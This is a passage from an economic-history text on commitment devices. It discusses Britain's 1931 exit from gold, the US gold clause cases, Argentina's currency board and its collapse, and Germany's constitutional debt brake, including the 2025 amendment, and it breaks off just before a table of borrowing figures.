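Unemployment and the deficit also don't easily explain why the run on the pound happened when it did. As Accominotti points out, both had been getting worse since 1929, and unemployment did not rise faster in 1931. The run started just after Germany restricted payments, and Accominotti traces the link through London's merchant banks, small private firms that guaranteed trade debts.

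Suppose a German importer bought goods from an exporter in Argentina and had to pay in three months. For a fee, a London bank signed a document promising to pay whoever held it on the due date. The exporter could sell the document for cash immediately, and the importer was supposed to send the money to the London bank before the due date. After 15 July, even solvent German importers could not send pounds, but the London bank still had to pay.

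Accominotti collected the balance sheets of 17 merchant banks. On average, 47 per cent of the banks' outstanding guarantees were for customers in Germany, Austria and Hungary who could no longer pay. At eight of the banks, including the three largest, these debts were greater than the bank's capital.

To find out whether this caused withdrawals, Accominotti compared the banks. Those whose stuck debts exceeded half their capital lost 64 per cent of their deposits on average, while the least exposed lost almost none. Depositors worried only about the pound would have withdrawn from all the banks alike, so the difference shows that they could tell the banks apart. The sample is small, and most of the deposit figures are for the end of the year, so we can't tell from them how much money left before 21 September.

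The Bank of England's help for these banks worked against its defence of the pound. From 15 July it bought £30 million of securities to put cash into the money market, and the Treasury had to relax the legal limit on notes issued without gold backing. The Bank also began to accept the unpaid German debts as security for loans, which it would normally have refused. Investors could see that the Bank was putting the banks ahead of the pound. In Paris the price of pounds for future delivery fell in mid-July and kept falling in August, even while official purchases held up the current price. On 5 August Keynes wrote that leaving gold was "nearly certain".

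US banks had also lent in Central Europe but came through the crisis better. Accominotti (2019), in *International banking and transmission of the 1931 financial crisis*, notes that the American lenders were mostly large, diversified banks, whereas many of the London firms were small and specialised in one region.

Accominotti's account explains the timing better than the others, but his 2012 article acknowledges that it does not explain why Bank rate stayed low. The article suggests that the Bank may have feared that a higher rate would drive business to other financial centres, add to the government's interest bill or raise unemployment. These explanations are compatible, since high unemployment and a weak budget made it hard for Britain to accept a rate of 8 per cent, and the German crisis exposed that weakness.

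The merchant banks' troubles also changed who wanted to stay on gold. Levinson would expect the bankers of the City of London to defend it, because their foreign business depended on trust in the pound. Seven of the Bank of England's 24 directors were partners in merchant banks. But the merchant banks' German customers owed them pounds, and a cheaper pound made those debts easier to repay. Accominotti observes that leaving gold was good news in the short run for the financial firms as well as for industry.

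The panic exception required Britain to keep paying gold or to resume quickly, though some people might have seen 1931 as a proper use of it. But Eichengreen and Sachs (1984), in *Exchange Rates and Economic Recovery in the 1930s*, found almost no mention in Britain of returning to gold once convertibility had ended.

### The United States breaks a written promise

The attack on the pound led to attacks on other currencies, and the Federal Reserve raised interest rates to protect the dollar. This made American bank failures worse. By the time Franklin Roosevelt became president in March 1933, a national banking panic was under way. He stopped banks from paying out gold and ordered the public to hand most of its gold coins to the Federal Reserve.

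American lenders had tried to get stronger protection against devaluation than the government's reputation. Many long-term contracts, including the government's own bonds, contained a gold clause. A $10,000 war bond held by John Perry, for example, promised payment "in United States gold coin of the present standard of value". If the government reduced the dollar's value in gold, the borrower would have to pay more dollars, and a lender who did not get them could sue.

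In *To assure uniform value to the coins and currencies* (1933), a joint resolution of 5 June, the U.S. Congress said that gold clauses interfered with its power to regulate the value of money. It declared them "against public policy", as quoted in the Treasury Department's *Statement on Gold Clause Resolution* (1974), and allowed debtors to pay the stated number of dollars in ordinary money, even under existing contracts.

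Roosevelt then reduced the dollar's gold content. As the U.S. Supreme Court's *Holyoke Water Power Co. v. American Writing Paper Co* (1937) records, the dollar had long contained 25.8 grains of gold that was nine-tenths pure. From 31 January 1934 it contained 15 and 5/21 grains. An ounce is 480 grains, so the price of an ounce of pure gold went from

480 / (0.9 × 25.8) = $20.67

to

480 / (0.9 × 15 5/21) = $35.

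Perry used the same ratio to calculate his claim, multiplying $10,000 by 25.8 and dividing by 15 5/21, and sued the government for $16,931.25.

The U.S. Supreme Court decided the cases together on 18 February 1935, by five votes to four. In the cases on private contracts, it accepted that gold clauses were meant to protect lenders against a fall in the currency's value. But it held that Congress could override them, because private parties cannot limit Congress's power over money by contract.

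Perry's case was different because the government was breaking its own promise. In *Perry v. United States* (1935), Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that Congress had no power to cancel that promise. If the government could repudiate its promise about the kind of money it would pay, the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned, it could also repudiate the amount it owed.

Perry still received nothing beyond the $10,000. He could recover only an actual loss, and Hughes found he had not shown one. If the government had paid him in gold coin, he could not lawfully have kept it, exported it or sold it for more than the official price. Prices had also fallen since 1918, so $10,000 bought more in 1935 than when the government issued the bond. The U.S. Supreme Court therefore said that paying him $16,931.25 would be "an unjustified enrichment".

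An obvious weakness of the argument is that Perry could not use gold coin because the government that owed it to him had made owning it illegal. McReynolds, writing for the four dissenting justices, called the result "repudiation of national obligations". Six months later the U.S. Congress, in *Authorizing exchange of coins and currencies and immediate payment of gold-clause securities* (1935), withdrew the right to sue the United States over such bonds, so that no later holder could sue with better proof of loss.

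The gold clause had turned a promise backed by reputation into one that a court could enforce, and the Supreme Court agreed that the government had broken it. But the government controlled both access to the courts and the law on owning gold, which determined the damages. Elster's point that a society has no outside enforcer applies almost literally.

The wartime exception does not cover the American exit either. The United States was at peace and held more gold than any other country, and Roosevelt wanted to raise prices rather than return to the old parity. Bordo and Kydland call the exit "a clear case of discretion".

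The United States continued to sell gold to foreign governments at $35 an ounce, and after the Second World War other countries tied their currencies to the dollar on that basis. By the 1960s foreigners held more dollars than the American gold stock could cover. On 15 August 1971 President Richard Nixon announced that he was suspending the sales "temporarily", but they never resumed.

### What leaving cost and what it gained

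If reputation was the enforcer, leaving gold should have hurt. Eichengreen and Sachs compared ten West European countries between 1929 and 1935 and found that those that had let their currencies fall furthest had generally recovered most. The line they fitted through the data was

industrial production in 1935 = 153.9 − 0.69 × gold value of the currency in 1935,

with 1929 set at 100 for both. Britain's currency stood at 59, for which the line gives production 13 per cent above its 1929 level. France had kept its old parity and stood at 100, for which the line gives production 15 per cent below. France, Belgium and the Netherlands, which stayed on gold longest, had still not got back to 1929 levels by 1935.

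They trace the difference to three effects in the countries that left the gold standard. Prices rose relative to wages, which made it more profitable for firms to increase production. Exports recovered, and central banks could lower interest rates because they no longer had to protect their gold.

Ten countries is a small sample, and a country's recovery might have affected its decision to leave the gold standard. Eichengreen and Sachs reply that devaluation came before recovery in every case, and that the faster-growing countries were gaining gold, so growth had not driven them out. They add that the decision depended heavily on a country's experience in the 1920s. French voters and politicians remembered the inflation of 1922 to 1926 and would not consider devaluing until 1936. Britain, which had worked hardest to restore its old parity, hesitated least to give it up. *The Macroeconomics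 of the Great Depression* (1994), a research survey, concludes that comparisons across countries have greatly strengthened the case that monetary shocks drove the Depression.

Governments that left the gold standard did not have to pay more to borrow at home. The Bank of England raised Bank rate to 6 per cent on the day Britain left, but by the end of June 1932 it had cut it to 2 per cent. That summer the Treasury asked holders of about £2 billion of war debt paying 5 per cent to accept 3.5 per cent instead, and the great majority agreed. In the United States the average yield on long-term government bonds fell from about 3.3 per cent in 1933 to 2.8 per cent in 1935, the year of the gold clause rulings.

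These figures don't prove that lenders forgave the breach. Interest rates fall in a slump because few businesses want to borrow, and savers had few safer places to put their money when so many countries were leaving gold. Still, the punishment meant to deter governments from leaving was small, at least over the next few years. France, Belgium and the Netherlands gave up several years of recovery by staying.

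Foreigners bore much of the harm when a country left gold. The Bank of France and the Dutch central bank held large sums in pounds and lost heavily when the pound fell. Eichengreen and Sachs also conclude, provisionally, that each devaluation hurt the country's trading partners by drawing demand away from them. They think a wider, coordinated devaluation would have sped up the recovery everywhere, because countries could then have expanded their money supplies together. The gold standard had no body that could organise such a devaluation or punish a country for leaving.

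## Making exit ruinous: Argentina's currency board, 1991–2002

Britain could stake its reputation on gold because it had kept the same promise for most of a century, but Argentina had no such record in 1991. After more than a decade of high inflation and several failed attempts to stop it, the country had fallen into hyperinflation in late 1989, and in February 1991 prices were still rising by 27 per cent a month. Few people would have believed an ordinary promise to hold the currency steady. The government therefore wrote the promise into law and, over the next decade, let it become more and more damaging to break.

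### One peso, one dollar

Argentina's Congress passed the Convertibility Law on 27 March 1991. The law required the central bank to sell US dollars to anyone at 10,000 australes each, which became one peso when Argentina changed its currency the following January. The central bank also had to hold international reserves equal in value to the money it issued, though up to a third of them could be Argentine government bonds that were in dollars and traded abroad. This allowance let the central bank lend small amounts to troubled banks, which a strict currency board cannot do.

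The backing rule stopped the government from printing money to cover its deficits. It also meant that, as under the gold standard, an outflow of reserves pushed up interest rates and the economy had to adjust through wages and prices.

*Living and Dying with Hard Pegs* (de la Torre, Levy Yeyati and Schmukler, 2003) compares the currency board law to Cortés burning his ships. Its framers hoped it would discipline the budget and wage bargaining as well as the central bank, and other contracts came to depend on it. Domingo Cavallo, the economy minister who introduced it, liked to point out that Argentina could legally leave the peg only if the peso became stronger than the dollar, because the central bank had to keep the dollar from rising above one peso but could let it fall below.

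The early results were very good. According to *The IMF and Argentina, 1991–2001* (2004), a review by the International Monetary Fund's Independent Evaluation Office, monthly inflation had dropped to 2.8 per cent by May 1991, and annual inflation was in single figures by mid-1993. The economy grew by an average of 6.4 per cent a year from 1991 to 1998, against 3.7 per cent for Latin America as a whole. People began to trust banks again, and deposits rose from 17 per cent of GDP at the end of 1994 to 26 per cent four years later.

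### How the cost of leaving grew

The first serious scare came when Mexico devalued its currency in December 1994. Investors expected Argentina to follow, and within a few weeks its banks had lost almost 20 per cent of their deposits. The government raised value-added tax from 18 to 21 per cent and cut public sector wages, although a presidential election was only months away. The peg survived, and the economy was growing again by 1996.

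The authorities then rebuilt the banking system to withstand another run. By 1998 banks had to keep a fifth of most short-term deposits in reserve. Foreign banks, which people expected to rescue their Argentine branches, increased their share of the system's assets from 15 per cent in 1994 to 73 per cent in 2000. By the end of the decade the banks could have lost about a third of their deposits without endangering the peg.

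These reforms made the peg easier to keep, but loans, deposits and government debt were also moving into dollars, which made it harder to abandon. Suppose a shopkeeper earns 1,000 pesos a month and owes $20,000. At one peso to the dollar, the debt equals 20 months of income. If the dollar costs 3.40 pesos, as it did at the end of 2002, the debt equals 68 months of income, because the shop's customers still pay in pesos. An exporter is safer because its customers pay in dollars. But Argentine firms that sold mainly at home owed a larger share of their debts in dollars than exporters did.

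A devaluation would bankrupt many borrowers with dollar debts, and then the banks that had lent to them. Because everyone could see this, the government's promise not to devalue became more believable. The law's framers had wanted a strong peso and had not planned for dollar debts, but de la Torre and colleagues call the debts a crucial ingredient of the scheme.

An obvious precaution was to make banks hold more capital against dollar loans to customers who earned pesos. But such a rule makes sense only if the peso might fall, so introducing it would have suggested that the government expected a devaluation. The government borrowed in dollars for a similar reason. Lenders charged more for loans in pesos because they feared a devaluation, and paying the extra would have meant insuring against something the government had promised would never happen. It also let the newly privatised utilities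 set their prices in dollars, which reassured their owners but meant that more people would suffer if the peso fell.

One regulation unintentionally favoured dollar loans. Banks had to hold more capital against loans with high interest rates, because regulators assumed these were riskier, and peso loans usually had higher rates.

Many savers protected themselves by holding dollar deposits in Argentine banks. These deposits were less safe than they looked, because the banks had lent many of the dollars to people who earned pesos. A dollar deposit was safe only as long as the peg held or the bank could find dollars elsewhere.

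De la Torre and colleagues think the dollar debts made confidence more volatile. In quiet periods, interest rates on pesos were only slightly higher than on dollars, because leaving the currency board seemed unthinkable. When something went wrong, the gap widened sharply, because savers knew how bad a devaluation would be. This fits the earlier point that raising the exit cost does not remove the danger of self-fulfilling doubt.

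### Recession and the IMF

From 1998, keeping the currency board also became more damaging. Russia defaulted that August, and lenders withdrew from developing countries generally. Brazil, Argentina's largest trading partner, devalued sharply in early 1999. The dollar was also rising against European currencies, and the peso, which was pegged to it, rose too.

Economists disagreed about how overvalued the peso was. Investment banks' estimates in the spring of 2000 included 7, 13 and 17 per cent, while a later World Bank estimate put it at about 50 per cent. Because the exchange rate was fixed, prices and wages had to fall to correct the overvaluation. Consumer prices fell by less than 2 per cent a year. Output shrank by 3.4 per cent in 1999 and by 0.8 per cent in 2000, when unemployment passed 15 per cent.

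The government had little room to borrow and spend its way out. Public debt had risen from 28 per cent of GDP in 1992 to 41 per cent in 1998, despite years of growth, and almost 90 per cent of it was in foreign currencies. Part of the rise came from old debts to pensioners and suppliers that the government recognised, often under court order, and that did not appear in the annual deficit.

Elster named the IMF as one of the few outside bodies that might hold a country to its word. Argentina had five successive IMF loan arrangements between 1991 and 2001 that required it to limit its deficit. It missed the annual deficit target every year from 1994 to 2001, even when the economy grew faster than forecast. The IMF granted waivers, loosened the targets or replaced one arrangement with another. In October 1998 the head of the IMF called Argentina's recent experience "exemplary".

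The IMF Independent Evaluation Office concludes that the IMF should have ended its lending relationship with Argentina when the country stopped carrying out its side of the agreement. For much of the 1990s the IMF could have done so with little harm, since Argentina was borrowing easily from private lenders. By 2001, refusing a payment would probably have brought down the peg, and many of the IMF's directors did not want to be responsible for that. The IMF had the same difficulty as the society Halac and Yared describe, whose only penalty also hurts those who impose it.

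### Why nobody planned for exit

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office thinks 1996 and 1997 may have been the last chance to leave the currency board without very high costs. Foreign money was flowing in, and the gap between peso and dollar interest rates was under 2 percentage points, so investors expected at most a small devaluation. An IMF staff paper of April 1997 suggested that a successful programme might create the conditions for an orderly exit, but nobody worked out what those conditions were.

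IMF staff began to study exit seriously only in 1999. In a memorandum that August, they concluded that leaving "would be extremely difficult, if not chaotic", and recommended budget cuts and labour reform to save the peg. They did not raise the subject with the Argentine government or the IMF's board because they feared that news of the talks would leak and start a run. They also treated the exchange rate as a member country's own business, although the board had recently said that staff should sometimes advise on how to leave a fixed rate.

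The IMF Independent Evaluation Office accepts that the danger of a leak was a reason to limit discussion at the IMF's board, but not to avoid the subject with the government. The government did not want to discuss it either. The peg was so popular that the main opposition party, which won the 1999 election, campaigned on a promise to keep it. President Carlos Menem had responded to Brazil's devaluation by proposing to replace the peso with the dollar.

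There was no public plan for leaving the currency board because such a plan would have weakened the commitment by lowering the cost of exit and revealing doubt. But the lack of a plan did nothing to prevent the recession, and it made a chaotic exit more likely. In May 2001, with the crisis well advanced, an IMF official told the Fund's board that "within the present monetary and exchange rate system, there is no contingency plan".

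### The collapse in 2001

By late 2000 Argentina could no longer borrow abroad on acceptable terms. The new president, Fernando de la Rúa, obtained a rescue package, which the government called a shield and advertised as worth almost $40 billion. The IMF's part was $13.7 billion. Interest rates fell for a few weeks, until it became clear that the government had overspent again. In March 2001 two economy ministers resigned within three weeks, the second after proposing spending cuts of about 1 per cent of GDP. De la Rúa brought back Cavallo, and Congress gave Cavallo special powers.

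Cavallo wanted to revive growth while keeping the peg, but several of his measures weakened the peg. In April he proposed to tie the peso to an average of the dollar and the euro once the two were equal in value. He also pushed out the head of the central bank, Pedro Pou, whom investors saw as a strict guardian of the currency. And he persuaded banks to buy $2 billion of government bonds, which they could count towards their required reserves.

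That month the government also changed the central bank's charter. Bonds that the bank took as security when lending to other banks no longer counted towards the one-third limit, so it could in principle create any number of pesos by lending against bonds. It stayed within the old limit all year, but de la Torre and colleagues say the change removed the issuance rule on which the currency board rested.

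In the debt swap that June, investors exchanged 52 old bonds, with a face value of about $30 billion, for five new ones that the government would repay later. The swap reduced the payments due soon but added heavily to later ones, because the new bonds paid nearly 10 percentage points more than US government debt. The same month, Cavallo introduced a subsidy for exporters and a matching duty on importers. For most trade, this was effectively a devaluation carried out through the budget.

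By July, Argentine banks would no longer lend to the government. Cavallo announced a "zero deficit" policy, and Congress made it law that month. The law required the government to cut all spending except interest by the same proportion whenever a deficit loomed. The government cut federal wages and contracts by 13 per cent, but it could not impose the cuts on the provinces and judged further reductions politically impossible. That year's public sector deficit was 6.2 per cent of GDP, double the 3.1 per cent that the IMF had projected in January. To reassure savers, Congress also passed a law that year declaring bank deposits untouchable.

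Meanwhile, the provinces had found a way to create money. Buenos Aires province ran out of pesos and began paying with small-denomination bonds called patacones, which people used as banknotes. Other provinces issued their own bonds, and the federal government issued the lecop, which it accepted for taxes. By December 2001 about 2.7 billion pesos' worth of these notes were in circulation, equal to 26 per cent of the official pesos. By March 2002 the total was 5.1 billion.

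Economists call such notes quasi-monies. They were a case of evasion, in which a rule stays formally in force while the activity it restricts moves outside its reach. The Convertibility Law limited the number of pesos the central bank could issue, but the limit did not cover these notes because they were legally debt. People could pay taxes with most of them at full value, so they never traded at a discount of more than 10 per cent against the peso. De la Torre and colleagues argue that even adopting the dollar would not have prevented the notes, because no monetary rule can by itself close a budget gap.

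In September the IMF raised its commitment to $22 billion and paid out $5 billion at once. Senior staff had met about a week before management decided on the increase and put the chance of success at 20 to 30 per cent at most. A clear majority of those present opposed the payment. Two of the board's directors abstained. Those in favour hoped mainly to buy time for a less disorderly solution, but neither the IMF nor the government had one ready.

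### The run and the exit

Depositors had been moving their savings since February, at first mostly from peso to dollar accounts, which suggests that they feared a devaluation more than the failure of their bank. Between December 2000 and November 2001, peso current and savings deposits at the 50 largest banks fell by 34 per cent on average, while dollar current and savings deposits grew by about 25 per cent. From the middle of 2001, people also began withdrawing money from the banks altogether.

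De la Torre and colleagues found little sign that depositors had singled out weak banks the way they had in London in 1931. Differences in the banks' condition accounted for 19 per cent of the variation in peso deposits that their statistical model could explain in 1997–99, and less than 4 per cent in 2000–01. The model explained little of the total variation in either period. Still, 47 of the 50 banks lost deposits, and Argentine, foreign and state-owned banks suffered alike.

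Savers withdrew more than $3.6 billion over three days at the end of November, bringing the year's losses to about $15 billion, or 20 per cent of all deposits. On 1 December the government limited cash withdrawals to $250 a week per account and restricted transfers abroad. People could still move money between accounts, but many paid for everyday things in cash. The measure became known as the *corralito*, or little fence.

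On 5 December the IMF announced that it would not make its next payment to Argentina. Protests and riots followed, the government declared a state of emergency on 19 December, and Cavallo and de la Rúa resigned. On 23 December Adolfo Rodríguez Saá, one of several presidents in less than two weeks, suspended payments on the foreign debt. In early January President Eduardo Duhalde ended the one-to-one rate. He fixed the rate for foreign trade at 1.40 pesos to the dollar and let the market set the rate for other transactions.

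Without intervention, the devaluation would have ruined borrowers who owed dollars and earned pesos. The government therefore converted dollar contracts into pesos by decree, at different rates for bank loans and deposits. A loan of $10,000 became a debt of 10,000 pesos, but a deposit of $10,000 became 14,000 pesos. A bank that had lent out that deposit now owed 14,000 pesos and was owed 10,000. To cover the difference, the government promised the banks bonds worth an estimated 14.6 billion pesos, although it was bankrupt itself. It also postponed the repayment of time deposits and linked the converted sums to consumer prices.

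Through these measures, the government used its power over contracts to shift much of the loss from exit to depositors, banks and future taxpayers, as the US government had shifted the loss from devaluation to bondholders in 1933. The deposit law gave savers no more protection than the gold clause had given Perry. But exit was still costly. Many people with converted savings wanted to turn them back into dollars, which pushed the peso down further. De la Torre and colleagues judged that bank lending and saving had been "all but wiped out".

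By the end of 2002 a dollar cost 3.40 pesos, and consumer prices had risen 41 per cent in a year. Unemployment went above 20 per cent and poverty rose sharply. Output fell 10.9 per cent in 2002, which brought the total decline since 1998 to nearly 20 per cent. Close to half of that decline came before the exit, during three years of defending the peg.

### Was it really a currency board?

Steve Hanke and Kurt Schuler, economists who favour currency boards, argue that Argentina never had an orthodox one. An orthodox board holds only foreign assets and must exchange domestic and foreign currency at the fixed rate in both directions, and the Convertibility Law required neither. On this view, the collapse is not evidence against orthodox currency boards.

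Argentina's departures from an orthodox currency board mattered in 2001. Cavallo loosened the central bank's charter that year, which added to savers' doubts, and a board with no power to lend would have had no such charter to loosen. But the bond allowance does not explain the recession, the overpriced peso or the dollar debts, all of which an orthodox board would also have allowed. The government could have loosened a stricter law too.

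Others blame the budget. Michael Mussa, a former IMF chief economist, considered weak fiscal policy the critical failure. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office partly agrees, tracing the country's vulnerability to the combination of weak budgets and an exchange-rate regime that needed strong ones. If Argentina had run surpluses in the good years, the government could have borrowed to soften the recession. Provincial politicians had little reason to save, because they gained from spending money that the federal government had to raise.

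Galiani, Heymann and Tommasi (2003), in *Great Expectations and Hard Times*, find both this explanation and the view that an overvalued peso doomed the scheme from the start incomplete. Budget deficits were noticeably smaller in the 1990s than in earlier decades, investors lent readily to the government for most of the period, and the exchange rate was free of pressure for years at a time. Any explanation has to account for why so many people acted as if the arrangement would last.

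Galiani and colleagues argue that Argentines came to believe they had become permanently richer. Private consumption rose by nearly 40 per cent between 1990 and 1994, and its value in dollars roughly doubled. Households, firms and the government then took on obligations they could meet only if incomes stayed high in dollars. Unlike the people in Kydland and Prescott's example, who build on a flood plain because they don't believe the government, Argentines took on dollar debts partly because they did believe it. Those debts made the government's promise of a fixed exchange rate more dangerous to break. Galiani and colleagues add that the fear of mass insolvency made governments of different parties unwilling to abandon the currency board even when the economy was in serious trouble.

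This account explains the timing better than overvaluation alone does, but it relies on beliefs that economists can only infer from what people spent and borrowed. Many Argentines were also moving savings abroad in case the optimism proved wrong.

The peg itself still deserves a large share of the blame. Argentina sold only a small part of its exports to the United States, and its economy did not rise and fall with the American one. A country like that will sooner or later need a different exchange rate, and if the rate cannot change, wages have to fall instead, which is slow and painful.

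### Less damaging ways out

De la Torre and colleagues compared, in hindsight, four ways of leaving the currency board. The simplest was to let the peso float and keep contracts unchanged. This would have corrected the exchange rate quickly, but savers would have rushed out of pesos, and borrowers with dollar debts would have gone bankrupt along with their banks.

They consider Argentina's route, converting contracts into pesos and then floating the peso, the worst of the four. It was possible only with a freeze on deposits, because anyone who heard of the plan beforehand would have withdrawn their dollars. For the same reason, no government could have chosen it calmly in advance.

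A third possibility was to adopt the dollar outright, preferably before 2001. This would have kept the promise that a peso was worth a dollar and might have prevented the run. Ecuador provides some evidence for this, since deposits there began to recover as soon as the government announced in January 2000 that it would adopt the dollar, even though it was in default and many large banks were insolvent. But Argentina's wages and prices would still have been too high, and the recession would have continued.

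They prefer a combination. The government would have declared all existing loans and deposits payable in dollars, which would have removed savers' main reason to run. It would then have merged the pesos and quasi-monies in circulation into a new floating currency for wages, taxes and everyday purchases. Argentines already saved in dollars and largely spent in pesos. Throughout the 1990s fewer than 10 per cent of current account deposits were in dollars, and people went on using pesos for daily payments even during the crisis.

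Borrowers who earned the new currency would still have owed dollars, so some banks would probably have failed. The currency might also have fallen sharply if people had been reluctant to accept it. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office suggests that the IMF could have used the money it lent in 2001 to soften an earlier exit. But De la Torre and colleagues concede that politicians would probably have backed a new currency only once a crisis was well under way.

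## Supermajorities and courts: Germany's debt brake

Argentina's currency board rested on an ordinary law, so ordinary majorities could loosen it in 2001 and abandon it in 2002. Germany gave its limit on government borrowing, known as the debt brake, much stronger legal protection. In 2009 it wrote the limit into its constitution, the Basic Law, which parliament can change only with two-thirds majorities in both chambers. Germany's constitutional court can also strike down a budget, and it did so in November 2023. The government obeyed the ruling, but sixteen months later parliament amended the debt brake.

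### What the rule allowed

Before 2009 the Basic Law generally let the federal government borrow only to pay for investment. According to *Sound public finances, stronger investment* (2025), an article by the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, this did little to limit debt because the law defined both investment and the exceptions broadly, and nobody had to check at year-end whether the government had complied. Debt rose for decades as a share of GDP, and the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009 was about to push it up further. The two largest political groups, the conservative CDU/CSU and the Social Democrats (SPD), were governing together and agreed on a stricter rule.

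Article 109 of the Basic Law requires the federal and state governments to balance their budgets, in principle, without borrowing. Article 115 allows the federal government a structural deficit (one that excludes the effects of booms and recessions) of up to 0.35 per cent of GDP. The states had no such allowance. The rule took effect in 2011, with a transition period for the federal government until 2015.

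In simplified form, the federal limit for a year is

permitted borrowing = 0.35% of GDP + cyclical allowance + net purchases of financial assets.

Suppose GDP is €4,300 billion, about its 2024 level. The first term is then €15 billion. Suppose also that output is 1.5 per cent below what the economy would produce in normal conditions, a shortfall of €64.5 billion. The federal budget loses roughly 20 cents in lower taxes and higher benefits for each euro of shortfall, so the cyclical allowance is about €13 billion. If the government also lends €5 billion to a state-owned company, it may borrow that too, because it expects the money back. The limit comes to €33 billion. In a boom with output 1.5 per cent above normal, the cyclical term would be minus €13 billion and the limit would drop to €7 billion.

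The escape clause covers natural disasters and unusual emergencies that are beyond the state's control and seriously strain its finances. In these cases, a majority of all members of the Bundestag, the lower house, can lift the limit if they adopt a repayment plan at the same time. A government with a secure majority can therefore declare an emergency by itself, though the Federal Constitutional Court can review the decision.

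An amendment to the Basic Law needs two-thirds of the members of the Bundestag and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, where the state governments sit. In practice, the government must usually win over at least one large opposition party. The debt brake can be amended this way, unlike the few principles, such as human dignity and the federal structure, that the Basic Law protects from any amendment.

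### From surpluses to emergencies

For most of the 2010s the rule was easy to keep, so those years provide little evidence of how strong the commitment was. Deficits fell, the government ran surpluses in some years, and in 2019 public debt dropped below 60 per cent of GDP, the reference value in the EU treaties. In years without an emergency, the federal government never used its whole borrowing allowance. The Bundesbank thinks the debt brake probably played an important part in this improvement, but it also credits a favourable economy and low interest rates.

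The Bundestag declared an emergency because of the pandemic in 2020, and again for 2021 and 2022. The emergency clause worked much as its drafters had intended, letting the government borrow far beyond the normal limit at low interest rates. Repayment was to start in 2028 for some of the loans and 2031 for the rest, and to last 31 years. Repayments would come to almost €11 billion a year between 2031 and 2058, so later governments would have to repay nearly all the debt.

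After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the government wanted to rebuild the armed forces over several years, which did not fit an emergency clause meant for sudden shocks. It agreed with the CDU/CSU, by then in opposition, to amend the Basic Law to exempt a separate €100 billion Armed Forces Fund from the debt brake. The amendment left the debt brake's formula unchanged but gave politicians a precedent for bypassing the limit by amendment.

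### The court enforces the rule

A coalition of the SPD, the Greens and the Free Democrats (FDP) took office in December 2021. The SPD and the Greens wanted to spend heavily on climate policy, while the FDP insisted on keeping the debt brake and not raising taxes. Parliament had authorised €60 billion of pandemic emergency borrowing for 2021 that the government turned out not to need, and this seemed to offer a way to satisfy all three parties. In early 2022 the coalition passed a supplementary budget for 2021 that moved this credit into a climate fund for use in later years.

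The transfer was attractive because the €60 billion counted as borrowing in 2021, when the limit was suspended, although the government would borrow and spend the money after the limit had returned. Like the provincial notes in Argentina, the transfer was a form of evasion.

Members of the CDU/CSU group challenged the budget, and on 15 November 2023 the Constitutional Court declared it void. The judges held that the coalition had not adequately explained how the climate spending would help overcome the pandemic emergency. They also held that a government cannot save emergency credit for use after the year for which parliament declared the emergency. Finally, they objected that parliament had passed the supplementary budget after the year it covered was over.

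The ruling against saving credit for later years affected much more than the climate fund. The Bundesbank reports that federal lawmakers cancelled about €250 billion of reserves built from emergency borrowing. Late in 2023, they also invoked the escape clause again for that year, because the government had already spent money that it could no longer count against earlier years.

In the American gold clause cases, the Supreme Court found that the government had broken its promise, but the bondholder got nothing. The German court, by contrast, cancelled the credit itself, and the government gave it up. The rule was enforced partly because the opposition gained politically from bringing the case, the kind of motive Madison had counted on.

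### How enforcement raised the pressure

The lost €60 billion would have paid for €15 billion of spending a year for four years, as much as the whole structural allowance in the example above. The money had also let three parties avoid choosing between their conflicting promises. Without it, they had to cut spending, raise taxes or suspend the debt brake, and at least one party objected to each option.

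In the dispute over the 2025 budget, Chancellor Olaf Scholz of the SPD wanted to declare another emergency because of the war in Ukraine. Christian Lindner, the FDP finance minister, refused, and on 6 November 2024 Scholz dismissed him. The coalition ended that day, and Germany held an early election on 23 February 2025.

The ruling was one of several causes. The economy had been shrinking, and the three parties disagreed about much else. Defence spending would have strained the budget even without the ruling, because the government expected to use up the Armed Forces Fund by the end of 2027 and then have to find about €30 billion a year within the normal limit. But the ruling made the dispute more urgent and the escape clause much less useful for long-term needs, which left an amendment as the main legal way to borrow more over several years.

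The debt brake constrained the government relatively little while it could move borrowing authority between years. Strict enforcement made the rule more burdensome to keep without making it harder to amend.

### The amendment of March 2025

The CDU/CSU under Friedrich Merz won the election after campaigning to keep the debt brake, but the centrist parties lost their two-thirds majority. The far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) and the Left party won 216 of the 630 seats in the new Bundestag, just over a third. The AfD opposed looser borrowing rules, and the Left opposed borrowing for rearmament, so together they could block an exemption for defence.

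Under the Basic Law, the old Bundestag keeps its full powers until the new one first meets, which was due on 25 March. In the old Bundestag, the CDU/CSU, the SPD and the Greens held 520 of the 733 seats, more than the 489 needed for an amendment. Merz and the SPD therefore decided to call the outgoing members back. They presented the plan on 4 March, a few days after a public quarrel between President Trump and Ukraine's president increased European doubts about American protection.

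The Greens refused at first, but agreed after winning a larger share of the money for climate policy. According to *Bundestag adopts historic fiscal package* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm Oppenhoff, members of the Left, the AfD, the FDP and the BSW applied to the Constitutional Court to stop the special session. The applications failed. On 18 March the Bundestag passed the amendment by 512 votes to 206, and the Bundesrat approved it three days later.

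The largest change exempts defence spending above 1 per cent of GDP from the limit. Defence here includes civil protection, the intelligence services and aid to countries under unlawful attack. With GDP at €4,300 billion, the first €43 billion still counts, so a government that spends €100 billion can borrow €57 billion outside the limit. It can also borrow every additional euro it chooses to spend on defence.

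The amendment also created a €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate protection, to be spent over twelve years. The states receive €100 billion of this, and another €100 billion goes to the climate fund that lost borrowing authority in 2023. The states together may now run structural deficits of up to 0.35 per cent of GDP, about €15 billion a year.

### What lenders charged for it

On 5 March 2025, the day after the announcement, the interest rate on ten-year German government bonds rose by about 0.3 percentage points, the largest one-day rise since around the time of reunification. But the rate had been only about 2.5 per cent, and the rise adds just about €300 million a year to the interest on €100 billion of new debt.

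The euro and German share prices rose on the same day as bond yields, which suggests that investors expected faster growth and a larger supply of bonds. If they had feared that Germany might not repay, they would more likely have sold the euro, shares and bonds together. The rise in yields therefore doesn't show that lenders were punishing a broken promise. As in Britain after 1931, lenders charged the government little for abandoning its commitment.

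The growing debt is likely to add more to interest costs than the change in the interest rate. According to *Der Finanzplan der Bundesregierung* (Scheuermeyer, 2026), a study for the state-owned development bank KfW, the finance ministry plans for federal interest payments to rise from €34 billion to about €81 billion a year by 2030. Part of that increase would have come anyway, because interest rates have been higher since 2022.

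### Borrowing since the amendment

Scheuermeyer divides federal borrowing into the part that the old formula still limits and the parts outside it. The figures are planned amounts in billions of euros.

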